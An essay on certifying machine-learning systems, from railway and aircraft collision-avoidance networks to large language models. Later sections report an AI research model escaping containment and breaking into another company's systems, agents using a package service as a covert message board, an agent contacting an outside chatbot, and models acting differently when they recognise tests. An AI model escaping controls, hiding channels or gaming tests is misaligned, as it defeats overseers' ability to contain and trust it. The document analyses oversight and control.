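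At the highest safety level, SIL 4, testing alone will not overcome the objections to machine learning in EN 50716. Braband and Schäbe calculated that it would take 300 million failure-free hours. A fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need 600 years to accumulate them.

SIL 4 may be the wrong target for this task, however. A train travelling at 160 km/h and slowing by 1 metre per second every second needs almost a kilometre to stop, so it will hit a fallen tree first seen 300 metres ahead, whether a driver or a perfect detector spots it. It would make more sense to require a network to detect obstacles at least as reliably as a good driver, at the same distances and in the same weather. Somebody would first have to measure how often drivers miss obstacles, and a supplier would still have to justify in writing its use of a technique that the standard discourages.

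## Making a small network checkable: aircraft collision avoidance

In aircraft collision avoidance, unlike obstacle detection on a railway, a computer file already contains the right answer to every input. Researchers have long used this task to test how thoroughly they can verify a neural network.

### A table of the best advisories

When two aircraft get dangerously close, an onboard collision avoidance system tells the pilot what to do, such as descend. Large airliners must carry a system called TCAS, which follows hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) explains that these rules became very hard to improve because even a small change could unpredictably affect the collision risk and the number of false alerts.

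Its successor, ACAS X, looks up the best advisory in a table of numbers. Regulators have accepted ACAS X as an international standard, with specifications published in 2018 for airliners and in 2020 for unmanned aircraft. The neural networks in this section are researchers' attempts to compress such tables and are not part of the standard.

Engineers calculate the table in advance by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment the aircraft would meet. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for a collision and 1 point for issuing an advisory. One second before the aircraft meet, both are at the same altitude, and the chance of a collision is 30% if the pilot does nothing and 5% if the pilot climbs. The expected penalty is therefore 30 points for doing nothing and 6 for climbing. If the intruder is well above instead, the expected penalty for doing nothing is only 0.5.

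Now go back another second. If doing nothing leads to each of those two situations half the time, it costs

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.25

If descending puts the intruder well above 90% of the time, it costs

0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.05

The best advisory is therefore to descend. The computer repeats this calculation for every situation and stores the cost of every option in a table. In flight, ACAS X estimates where the aircraft probably are. It then averages the stored costs over those possibilities, interpolating between table entries, and picks the option with the lowest average.

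The program that reads the table is simple, but nobody can review the table by reading it. Engineers test it in flight and in simulated encounters based partly on nine months of American radar data. Some entries look wrong at first. For example, Katz and colleagues show that the table can return "no advisory" just before a collision, because by then neither climbing nor descending would help.

### Compressing the table into networks

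The version for unmanned aircraft also recommends turns, which makes its table very large. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each possible previous advisory. Each table stores five costs for each of nearly 90 million situations. Together, the tables hold about 2.2 billion numbers, which would take up over 2 GB even at one byte each. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), an aircraft would need at least 4 GB of memory to use the horizontal table, even after engineers made it about 180 times smaller. A recent flight management computer has 512 MB.

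*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes training networks to approximate the table. The best-known set has 45 networks, each with 300 units in six layers and about 13,300 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, the whole set takes up about 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

The 2018 paper reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. But Boniol and colleagues compared five of the widely used networks with the tables entry by entry and found that they agreed on only 57% to 70% of the entries that advised a turn, compared with 92% to 99% of those that gave no advisory.

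Both results can be correct, because a gentle left turn may avoid a collision even if the table recommends a sharp one. But an average over all situations would hide the disagreement, since most situations need no advisory.

### Proving a property of a network

Engineers can try to prove that a network never gives a particular kind of bad advice, such as turning towards a nearby aircraft. Most of these networks use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs.

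Here is a network with two such units. The input x lies between −1 and 1:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method passes bounds from layer to layer. Since a and b each lie between 0 and 1, y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the 1.5 limit, because the method does not account for a and b never both being 1.

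A solver can instead split the problem into cases. If x is positive or zero, unit b is off and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, unit a is off and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. When x is between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 1, because the x terms cancel. Keeping each bound as a formula in x preserves the connection between the units, which was lost with the simple bounds.

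Verification tools cannot split every unit in a network of 300, because the units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off. The tools instead use bounds to find the units that cannot switch within the range of inputs, and split only some of the others.

### From Reluplex to current tools

Reluplex, a solver published in 2017, showed that proofs about networks of this size were possible. Its developers checked ten properties of the collision avoidance networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that these checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished, so Christensen and colleagues seem too generous when they write that Reluplex proved the set. The competition still uses these properties, as 186 problems, but now allows under two minutes for each.

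The field has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part that year, and the 2026 results cover 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds like those in the example with case splitting, and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding an input that violated it in 1,182.

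The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, but the problems for the large ones were narrow. A typical problem is to determine whether slightly changing the pixels of one particular image could change its classification, and a proof for that image does not cover other images.

Even narrow verification problems can be too hard to solve. The competition report describes 60,000 of them, drawn from six image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of these problems within 1,000 seconds each. One classifier was right on 84% of its test images, but the tool could prove for only 66% that small changes to the image would not affect the answer.

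The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although an AI model wrote most of it in two months. An aviation team that relied on such a tool would have to qualify it or check its results another way. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that other software can check, which should make this easier.

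Many verification tools model the network using exact real numbers, but a flight computer rounds after each operation, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof may fail in the aircraft.

### Storing every case the network gets wrong

Proving ten properties would still leave most of a network's advice unchecked. A Safety Net is a way to guarantee the advice at every point in the table. Engineers train a network, run it on every entry and compare its advice with the table's. Wherever the two differ, the engineers store the correct advisory in a second, smaller table of exceptions. In flight, the computer looks in the exceptions table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

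Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems, one that recommends turns and one that recommends climbs and descents. They compared three kinds of unit and various network sizes, and trained each combination five times. Networks with three to five layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. In the smaller networks, training the network to learn only the best advisory instead of every option's score typically reduced errors at least tenfold.

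They also tested the networks on their training data. Engineers normally avoid this, but here the networks are meant to memorise the examples, because the data contain every input the finished system will accept.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
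| Size of the exceptions table | 1.5 MB | 221.4 MB |
| Total size | 4.8 MB | 222.8 MB |

The horizontal system is about 860 times smaller than the 4 GB table, and the vertical one is about 18 times smaller. Both would fit in 512 MB. On a desktop processor, they took less than 50 microseconds on average to produce an advisory, and ACAS X needs only one per second. However, certification would require a worst-case time on the aircraft's own computer.

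The Safety Net also has a useful generalisation bound, which EASA asks for and most networks lack. The bound is zero at the table's entries, because the team has checked every one. Even a poor network would achieve this bound, but with a larger exceptions table.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies only to the entries in the table, which form a grid. The Safety Net rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest grid point, whereas ACAS X interpolates between points. In the horizontal system, two neighboring distances on the grid are 40,000 and 48,000 feet, so rounding can change the distance by up to 4,000 feet. The grid is much finer at close range, where errors matter more.

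Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net, from 2021, that did cover the space between grid points. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to try to prove that the network agreed with the original table throughout each box. If they could not prove this for a box, they added it to the exceptions table. However, they covered only one combination of aircraft speeds and one value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

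The size comparison is also less impressive than it looks, because the 4 GB table belongs to the real ACAS X, while the Safety Nets replace the much smaller tables of the simplified systems. A plain list of the best advisories for those systems, at one byte per entry, would take about 2 MB for the horizontal system and 35 MB for the vertical one, which is less than the Safety Nets take in both cases. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the exceptions more efficiently would cut the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MB, making it smaller than the plain list.

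A full-size Safety Net might save more memory, but nobody has built one. The simplified horizontal system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, about 120 knots, while the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full version would have about 1.2 billion entries for each network, over 20,000 times as many. With 40 networks and the same error rate, the exceptions table would need 168 million entries, or about 2.2 GB at 13 bytes each. That is much less than the 48 GB a plain list would take, but it still would not fit in 512 MB.

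A Safety Net also reproduces any mistakes in the original table. If the engineers misjudged how quickly pilots respond, the network and its exceptions will repeat the resulting bad advice.

### Is the network needed at all?

Boniol and colleagues compress the full horizontal tables with binary decision diagrams instead of a network. These diagrams are flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the input that store identical branches only once. Neighbouring situations usually need the same advisory, so the charts contain many identical branches. Reordering the questions reduced one chart from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. At 16 bytes per node, that chart would cover nearly 90 million situations in less than 8 MB.

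Like the Safety Net, the chart gives only the best advisory at each grid point, so it omits the costs that ACAS X uses for interpolation. But it matches the table's best advisory at every grid point without an exceptions table, and engineers can check its properties directly.

This seems a better choice for certification unless a network turns out to be much smaller at full size. Engineers could check the Safety Net exhaustively only because a table already defined every right answer, and with such a table they may not need machine learning.

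### Airport signs, where no table exists

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and a NASA contractor studied a network that finds and classifies the signs beside runways and taxiways. Nobody can list every image of a sign that a camera might record, so the requirements have to be statistical. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel's *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* requires the network to detect signs with a precision of at least 95%, and describes its system-level figures as "selected arbitrarily". The final data were 500 images from a flight simulator and about 50 from real videos.

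Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, argue that this system could meet DO-178C at level D, where it would only inform a pilot who can also see the signs. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace the weights or show that tests cover them. This is a fair reading of the standard, but it works because level D requires so little, and the network is no easier to check.

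A later version could warn the crew or brake the aircraft if the aircraft was about to pass a sign without permission. That makes it level C, where the missing objectives apply. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses two networks with different designs. Different people developed them in different programming languages and trained them on images from different simulators. A simple monitor compares the results and blocks the output if the networks disagree about the sign's type or position. The researchers argue that each network then needs only level D evidence, although the whole system is level C.

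The paper examines 23 objectives that level C adds. It meets 14 directly and covers four by testing the network model instead of the final code. For the other five, which include traceability and structural coverage, it relies on the two networks checking each other.

That argument depends on the networks rarely making the same mistake. Suppose each is wrong on 5% of images. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25%. But if 2% of images are so foggy or badly lit that both networks always fail on them, both are wrong on about 2.1%, more than eight times as many. The monitor may not catch these failures, because if both networks miss a sign, their outputs agree and the aircraft does not brake.

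The different designs and simulators should make shared errors less likely, but both sets of images follow the same data requirements. These requirements only cover distances of 10 to 16 metres, although the original system requirements cover signs up to 75 metres away. Both networks may therefore share a weakness at longer distances, much as the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared faults.

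The study measures how closely the networks agree about a sign's position, not how often both are wrong. The monitor is also fairly tolerant, because the researchers wanted the system to be available at least 95% of the time. It accepts two boxes of equal size even if one is shifted sideways from the other by half its width.

Measuring shared errors would take many realistic, labelled images of airports. The level D study set aside about 150 simulated images for testing. If two networks were never wrong together on 150 independent images, engineers could be 95% confident only that the rate of shared errors was below about 2%. Collecting more images could lower that limit, but engineers could never check every possible image the way Christensen and colleagues checked every entry in their tables.

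## How far the approach carries over to large general-purpose AI models

A network that recognises airport signs performs one task. A large language model, which learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of documents, may draft a contract in one conversation and operate a computer in the next. Its developer sells it as a general-purpose product and cannot know what customers will ask of it.

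Aviation, nuclear power and the railways could certify software because six conditions held, at least roughly. Large language models meet few of these conditions today, though developers or governments could create some of the missing ones.

| Condition | Certified systems | Large language models today | Could anyone supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded function | One task, such as tripping a reactor | Whatever the user asks | Partly, in products built for one task |
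| Written specification | Requirements that testers can check | Examples and general instructions | Only for narrow tasks |
| Stable product | The same approved version for years | Frequent new versions | Yes, at a cost |
| Defined environment | Known sensors, speeds and equipment | Any text, and often websites and tools | Partly, by restricting access |
| Known safe state | Often one, such as stopped trains | Stopping works only before the harm is done | For some uses |
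| Regulator able to refuse approval | Yes | Mostly the developer's own decision | Yes, by law |

### Function, specification and environment

An airline can instruct a language model to answer only questions about baggage, but the model may still be able to write malicious software. Under DO-178C, a team would have to remove code that served no requirement or show that it could not run by accident. Nobody can reliably do either for an unwanted ability in a trained model, because the weights that produce it also help with other tasks.

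Zietsman accepts that tracing code to requirements fails for AI models, and proposes applying the idea to the documents that govern them. One such document is the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user's message. Reviewers can check whether it defines success, explains how to verify the output, and states when the instructions expire. In a companion study, 37% of AI governance documents fell below the quality threshold, though Zietsman is also promoting his own framework for writing such documents.

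Companies could adopt this idea immediately, but it covers only half of what aircraft engineers do. They also test whether the program meets its requirements, and a language model may fail to follow a clear prompt. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the form of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

The environment is hard to define because models increasingly work as agents, which use tools and take actions. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model got past controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026), agents meant to be isolated from one another had used an internal service for software packages as a message board. This resembles interference between processor cores, but a capable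 agent may search for hidden channels, which avionics programs do not do.

### Versions, safe states and the power to refuse

Freezing a model's weights does not freeze the whole product, because the system prompt, the tools and the documents that the model searches also affect its answers. Models also usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Engineers can turn this randomness off, but doing so changes the product. Zietsman suggests that a governing document should expire when its context changes, unless the company shows that it still applies. A frozen model also keeps its known weaknesses while attackers look for more, much as known faults can remain in avionics software because approving a fix is costly.

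OpenAI has built something close to a railway's fail-safe stop, in which a signal turns red if the power is cut. According to 日本時事新聞, a central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Frontier models (the most capable ones) also stop if the control system becomes unavailable.

A way to stop a model quickly helps only after someone decides to use it. On 20 September 2026, a training agent exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. Stopping a model also does not recall messages it has already sent or delete copies it has made of files. If a hospital depends on a model, stopping the model may also cause harm.

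The power to refuse approval is in principle the easiest condition to meet, because it requires a law rather than a scientific advance. Levy and Perl report that the United States had no binding federal AI legislation as of early 2026. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but they can release these models without official approval.

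*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities, and the safeguards required at each. Federal examiners would work inside AI companies with full access to their models. The examiners would have the authority to make decisions but would still need evidence to base them on.

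### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) try to supply that evidence by borrowing from formal proof. They argue that developers of dangerous systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as makers of aircraft and reactors do. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Testing alone does not provide such theory. Experts examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day.

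Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then either proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

Suppose an AI model designs DNA sequences for a machine that makes them. The world model relates sequences to diseases, and the specification sets the highest acceptable risk that a sequence could help someone produce a pathogen. The machine makes a sequence only if the verifier can show that its risk is within that limit. Nobody has to understand how the AI model designed the sequence. Run-time monitors in aircraft work on the same principle.

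The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, had earlier proposed starting with hardware. Engineers would prove that basic chips and sensors meet their specifications and reveal any tampering, then combine them into larger systems with proofs of their own. Simpler products could come first, such as AI chips that work only in an approved location or for a limited time.

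A guarantee can allow for an imperfect world model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that it shows to be safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, the probability is 99% for 100 steps, 90% for 1,000 and 37% for 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving some systems for a limited period, after which they must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. The difficulty is finding a trustworthy value for ε.

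### Specifying harm and modelling the world

Railway engineers can write the requirement "the two signals are never green together" in one line. "Never give harmful advice" is harder to specify, because whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that a measurable substitute for harm may no longer reflect actual harm once a system optimises for it. For example, if the specification for an AI health adviser counted hospital admissions as harm, the adviser could satisfy it by persuading sick people to stay at home.

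Proponents of the approach answer that engineers can often specify safety for a whole system even when they cannot specify a component's task. For example, nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but it is much easier to state the rule that a car must not hit one. This works well for cars and laboratory machines but helps much less with a chatbot, whose effects depend almost entirely on what people do with its answers.

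Other critics focus on the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the approach only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time identifying specific threats directly. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that accurate enough data would be hard for software to obtain even with such rules. He is extremely sceptical that proofs will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

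Certified industries have faced a milder form of this problem. A train controller that has been proved correct will still brake too late if its data omits a slope, but surveyors can measure the slope. The problem is worse for general-purpose AI models because nobody can list all the ways millions of people might respond to a persuasive message.

A co-author of the 2024 paper replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 2024 paper had anticipated the objection, arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers testing, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

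Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This seems too optimistic, because a verifier has to cover every plan that the specification should exclude, while an attacker needs to predict the result of only one. The proposal is most convincing where a machine can take only a few kinds of action whose effects engineers already understand.

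### Certificates based on sampling

Levy and Perl want to certify AI with statistics instead of proof. An authority would set an acceptable failure probability and define the range of inputs. A tool called RoMA would then test the model on random variations of an input and estimate how often it gets them wrong, without access to the model's weights. A second tool, gRoMA, combines the results for many inputs. On small collision avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculations took hours.

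Separating the political decision about acceptable risk from the measurement is a good idea because it would stop developers from choosing a threshold after seeing their results. But the method estimates rare failures by assuming that the model's scores follow a bell curve. If 1,000 samples give an average score of 0.2 for the strongest wrong answer, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then a score of 0.5 is six standard deviations above the average. If that score counts as a failure, the bell curve gives a failure probability of about one in a billion. Yet the highest of 1,000 samples would typically be only about three standard deviations above the average, so this estimate comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

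RoMA checks whether the scores fit a bell curve, but 1,000 samples provide little evidence about events that rare. Levy and Perl concede that the assumption does not always hold, for example when language models read text with random character changes. They also exclude deliberate attacks. That may be reasonable for the car braking system in their demonstration, but many of the worst fears about language models concern deliberate misuse.

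### Safety cases written by developers

AI companies have shown more interest in safety cases, also known as assurance cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

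OpenAI's guidelines for AI training safety require some internal opposition, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Another staff member must look for holes in the safety argument and write a dissent, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to check the claims. The company should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new security flaw could invalidate the argument.

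In November OpenAI followed this with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, use by staff and release to customers. Models must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. Once staff start using a model, it may have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. This makes isolation less effective, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment.

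OpenAI's use of several layers of protection is an advance on releasing a model because its test results look good. But OpenAI, like a reactor designer, cannot assume that the layers fail independently, because a model able to escape its isolation might also be able to deceive the software that monitors it.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases from the viewpoint of engineers who work on traditional safety cases. They complain that most of the research is about whether a finished model is safe to deploy. In other industries, engineers begin the safety argument with the first design decisions and continue it until the product is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, not simply because it passed its tests. Without that history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a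 document that justifies a decision already made.

OpenAI's newer guidelines partly address this criticism because they apply during training. An older criticism, that the company writing the argument also decides whether to accept it, still applies. The board's safety committee supervises the process, but nobody outside the company can refuse approval as the FAA can.

### When a model recognises a test

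Tests provide much of the evidence in these safety cases, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system could look for features found only in the test environment. In its September guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models do this and whether they then change their behaviour.

Suppose a model recognises a fraction d of tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in ordinary use is about

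3/(n(1 − d))

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, and only the tests it doesn't recognise as tests count as evidence, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.03% if it recognises none of them, 0.3% if it recognises 90%, and 3% if it recognises 99%. Developers can estimate the share of tests a model recognises by looking for signs of recognition in its written reasoning, but a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it.

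Ordinary software can also detect tests. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced emissions when it detected laboratory conditions. But people had written that software deliberately, and investigators could find the relevant code. Nobody can yet search a large model's weights for such behaviour and be confident of finding it. Aviation's rule that tests must resemble real operation is therefore more important for language models and harder to satisfy.

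### What could transfer in part

Assurance levels are probably the easiest part of certification to transfer. A product that drafts emails needs less evidence than one that recommends drug doses, even if both use the same model weights. However, levels based on intended use do not cover theft or misuse. A general-purpose model approved for drafting emails might help somebody attack a power station, which an approved altitude adviser cannot do. General-purpose models therefore need two levels, one for the intended use and one for the worst use anybody could make of them.

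A narrow interface can limit which wrong actions a language model can take, as the nuclear regulators suggest for other neural networks. A railway could let a model propose temporary speed limits from track inspection reports, but accept only limits below the permanent one. Staff would still have to read the reports in case the model missed a damaged rail. A narrow interface also removes much of the flexibility that people buy general-purpose models for.

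Independent review could start without any breakthrough. After the July escape, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports alongside OpenAI's. Aviation both investigates incidents and approves designs beforehand, though, and approving a model beforehand is harder than investigating an incident. An outside examiner who sees the training data, failed tests and internal disagreements could judge a safety case much better than one who sees only the final document.

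### Proofs of the code that AI writes

Engineers can verify a program in the usual way even if a language model wrote it. If the model also supplies a formal proof, a separate program can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write such a checker in a few hundred lines of code, so nobody has to trust the AI or read the whole proof.

Language models have quickly become better at writing programs that provably meet formal specifications. *A benchmark for vericoding*, published in 2025 by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, tested models on this task. They solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, a programming language whose tools do much of the proving automatically, 44% in a version of Rust with added proofs, and 27% in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in general. On Dafny tasks that required only the proof, success had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have since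 become much stronger at mathematics, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI combined 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

Full proof has been too slow and expensive for most software. An AI model could probably now do much of the engineers' work of guiding a prover, which could greatly reduce the cost of verification.

The total cost of verification will fall by a smaller percentage than the cost of proofs. If proofs take up 60% of a project's verification budget and AI makes them ten times cheaper, the budget falls to 46% of what it was, because people still have to write the specification, test the hardware and convince the authority. Benchmark success rates do not measure these remaining costs, and the benchmark provided specifications that were already written.

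Specifications also become the obvious place for mistakes. If a programmer wants a function that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in order, a function that always returns an empty list meets the specification. An AI model that writes both the program and the specification might produce a valid proof that a useless program meets its specification. Reviewers would have to focus on the specification, which is the part DO-178C does least to check.

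### Evidence from service

The main alternative to these methods is to put a system into service carefully and count what goes wrong. Waymo's driverless cars show that this can work well, even though nobody proved their neural networks correct or traced the networks' weights to requirements. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the cars had covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

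Injury crashes are common enough to count. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers would have had 500 such crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 90. Random variation could easily move Waymo's count up or down by about 19, so the reduction would be between roughly 78% and 86%, a large improvement in either case.

Deaths are much rarer. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than American drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The arithmetic is the same as for failure-free testing of aircraft software. Waymo's cars have now driven almost exactly that far, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

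Service records are also reliable evidence only if conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people might drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them. Waymo also changes its software, so its total combines the records of different versions. Combining them matters less when the safety advantage is large and each new version keeps performing well.

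Large language models handle so many conversations that developers could measure many ordinary harms, such as dangerous medical advice, in the same way, provided somebody checks a fair sample of the answers. They could not show in this way that catastrophes are rare enough. If society would accept at most one catastrophe from AI models every 10,000 years, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years of service without one. If a company replaces its model after six months without a catastrophe, that record rules out, with the same confidence, only a rate above about six a year.

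Copies of a model share the same weights, so a trick that works on one may work on all of them. A million copies running for six months therefore do not provide half a million years of independent evidence. Engineers can use data from one car crash to prevent the next, but the first catastrophe caused by a general-purpose model could be the event they most needed to prevent.

Developers can learn more from near misses, as the aviation industry does. OpenAI treated its model's July escape from containment as a "warning shot" and tightened its controls. Counting escapes can show whether containment is improving, but estimating the probability of a catastrophe from that count would require knowing how often an escape leads to one.

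### Competition and the capability given up

Safety requirements in aviation apply to every manufacturer. When authorities asked for evidence about interference between processor cores, all suppliers of critical avionics faced the same problem, so a careful company did not lose sales to one that ignored it. An AI company that imposes limits on itself can lose sales to competitors that do not.

In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of this kind while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI paused again in September and said this came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports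 that Altman thinks the shift towards safety will be costly but worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies.

These pauses show that a company can accept limits on its own for a few weeks. They are little evidence of whether it could do so for years, as companies in the nuclear and aviation industries routinely do while waiting for approval. OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and supports California bills on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors. Such rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, though they might burden small competitors more than large ones.

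On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all frontier developers accept shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. Aviation authorities have answers to all three questions. They also grade software by the harm its failure could cause, which perplexity does not measure, since a mediocre model that controls a power grid could do more damage than a more capable one with no outside connections.

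Opponents of strict limits argue that these models are valuable because they are general. If developers had to specify every use in advance, they would have to give up most of what the product can do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the statement containing the proposal, also says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, citing scientific discovery, new treatments and defence against cyberattacks. Delay can lead to deaths, as it did when American railways waited for automatic braking. A country that restricts its own developers may also come to depend on models from a country that does not.

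Supporters answer that certified industries gave up a great deal and still prospered. Airliners flew for years with most of their processor cores switched off, and reactors still use hard-wired circuits where a computer could do more. Many AI products would lose little from tighter limits. A customer service model does not need to write malicious software, and a tool that summarises medical records does not need access to the open internet.

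The case for this approach is convincing for products with a clear task, especially when a failure could kill people and a simpler program could do the job almost as well. It is less convincing for research and cyber defence, where the most useful abilities are often the dangerous ones. A model that finds security flaws for a hospital can also find them for a criminal, and if only defenders obeyed a limit on this ability, the hospital would be worse off.
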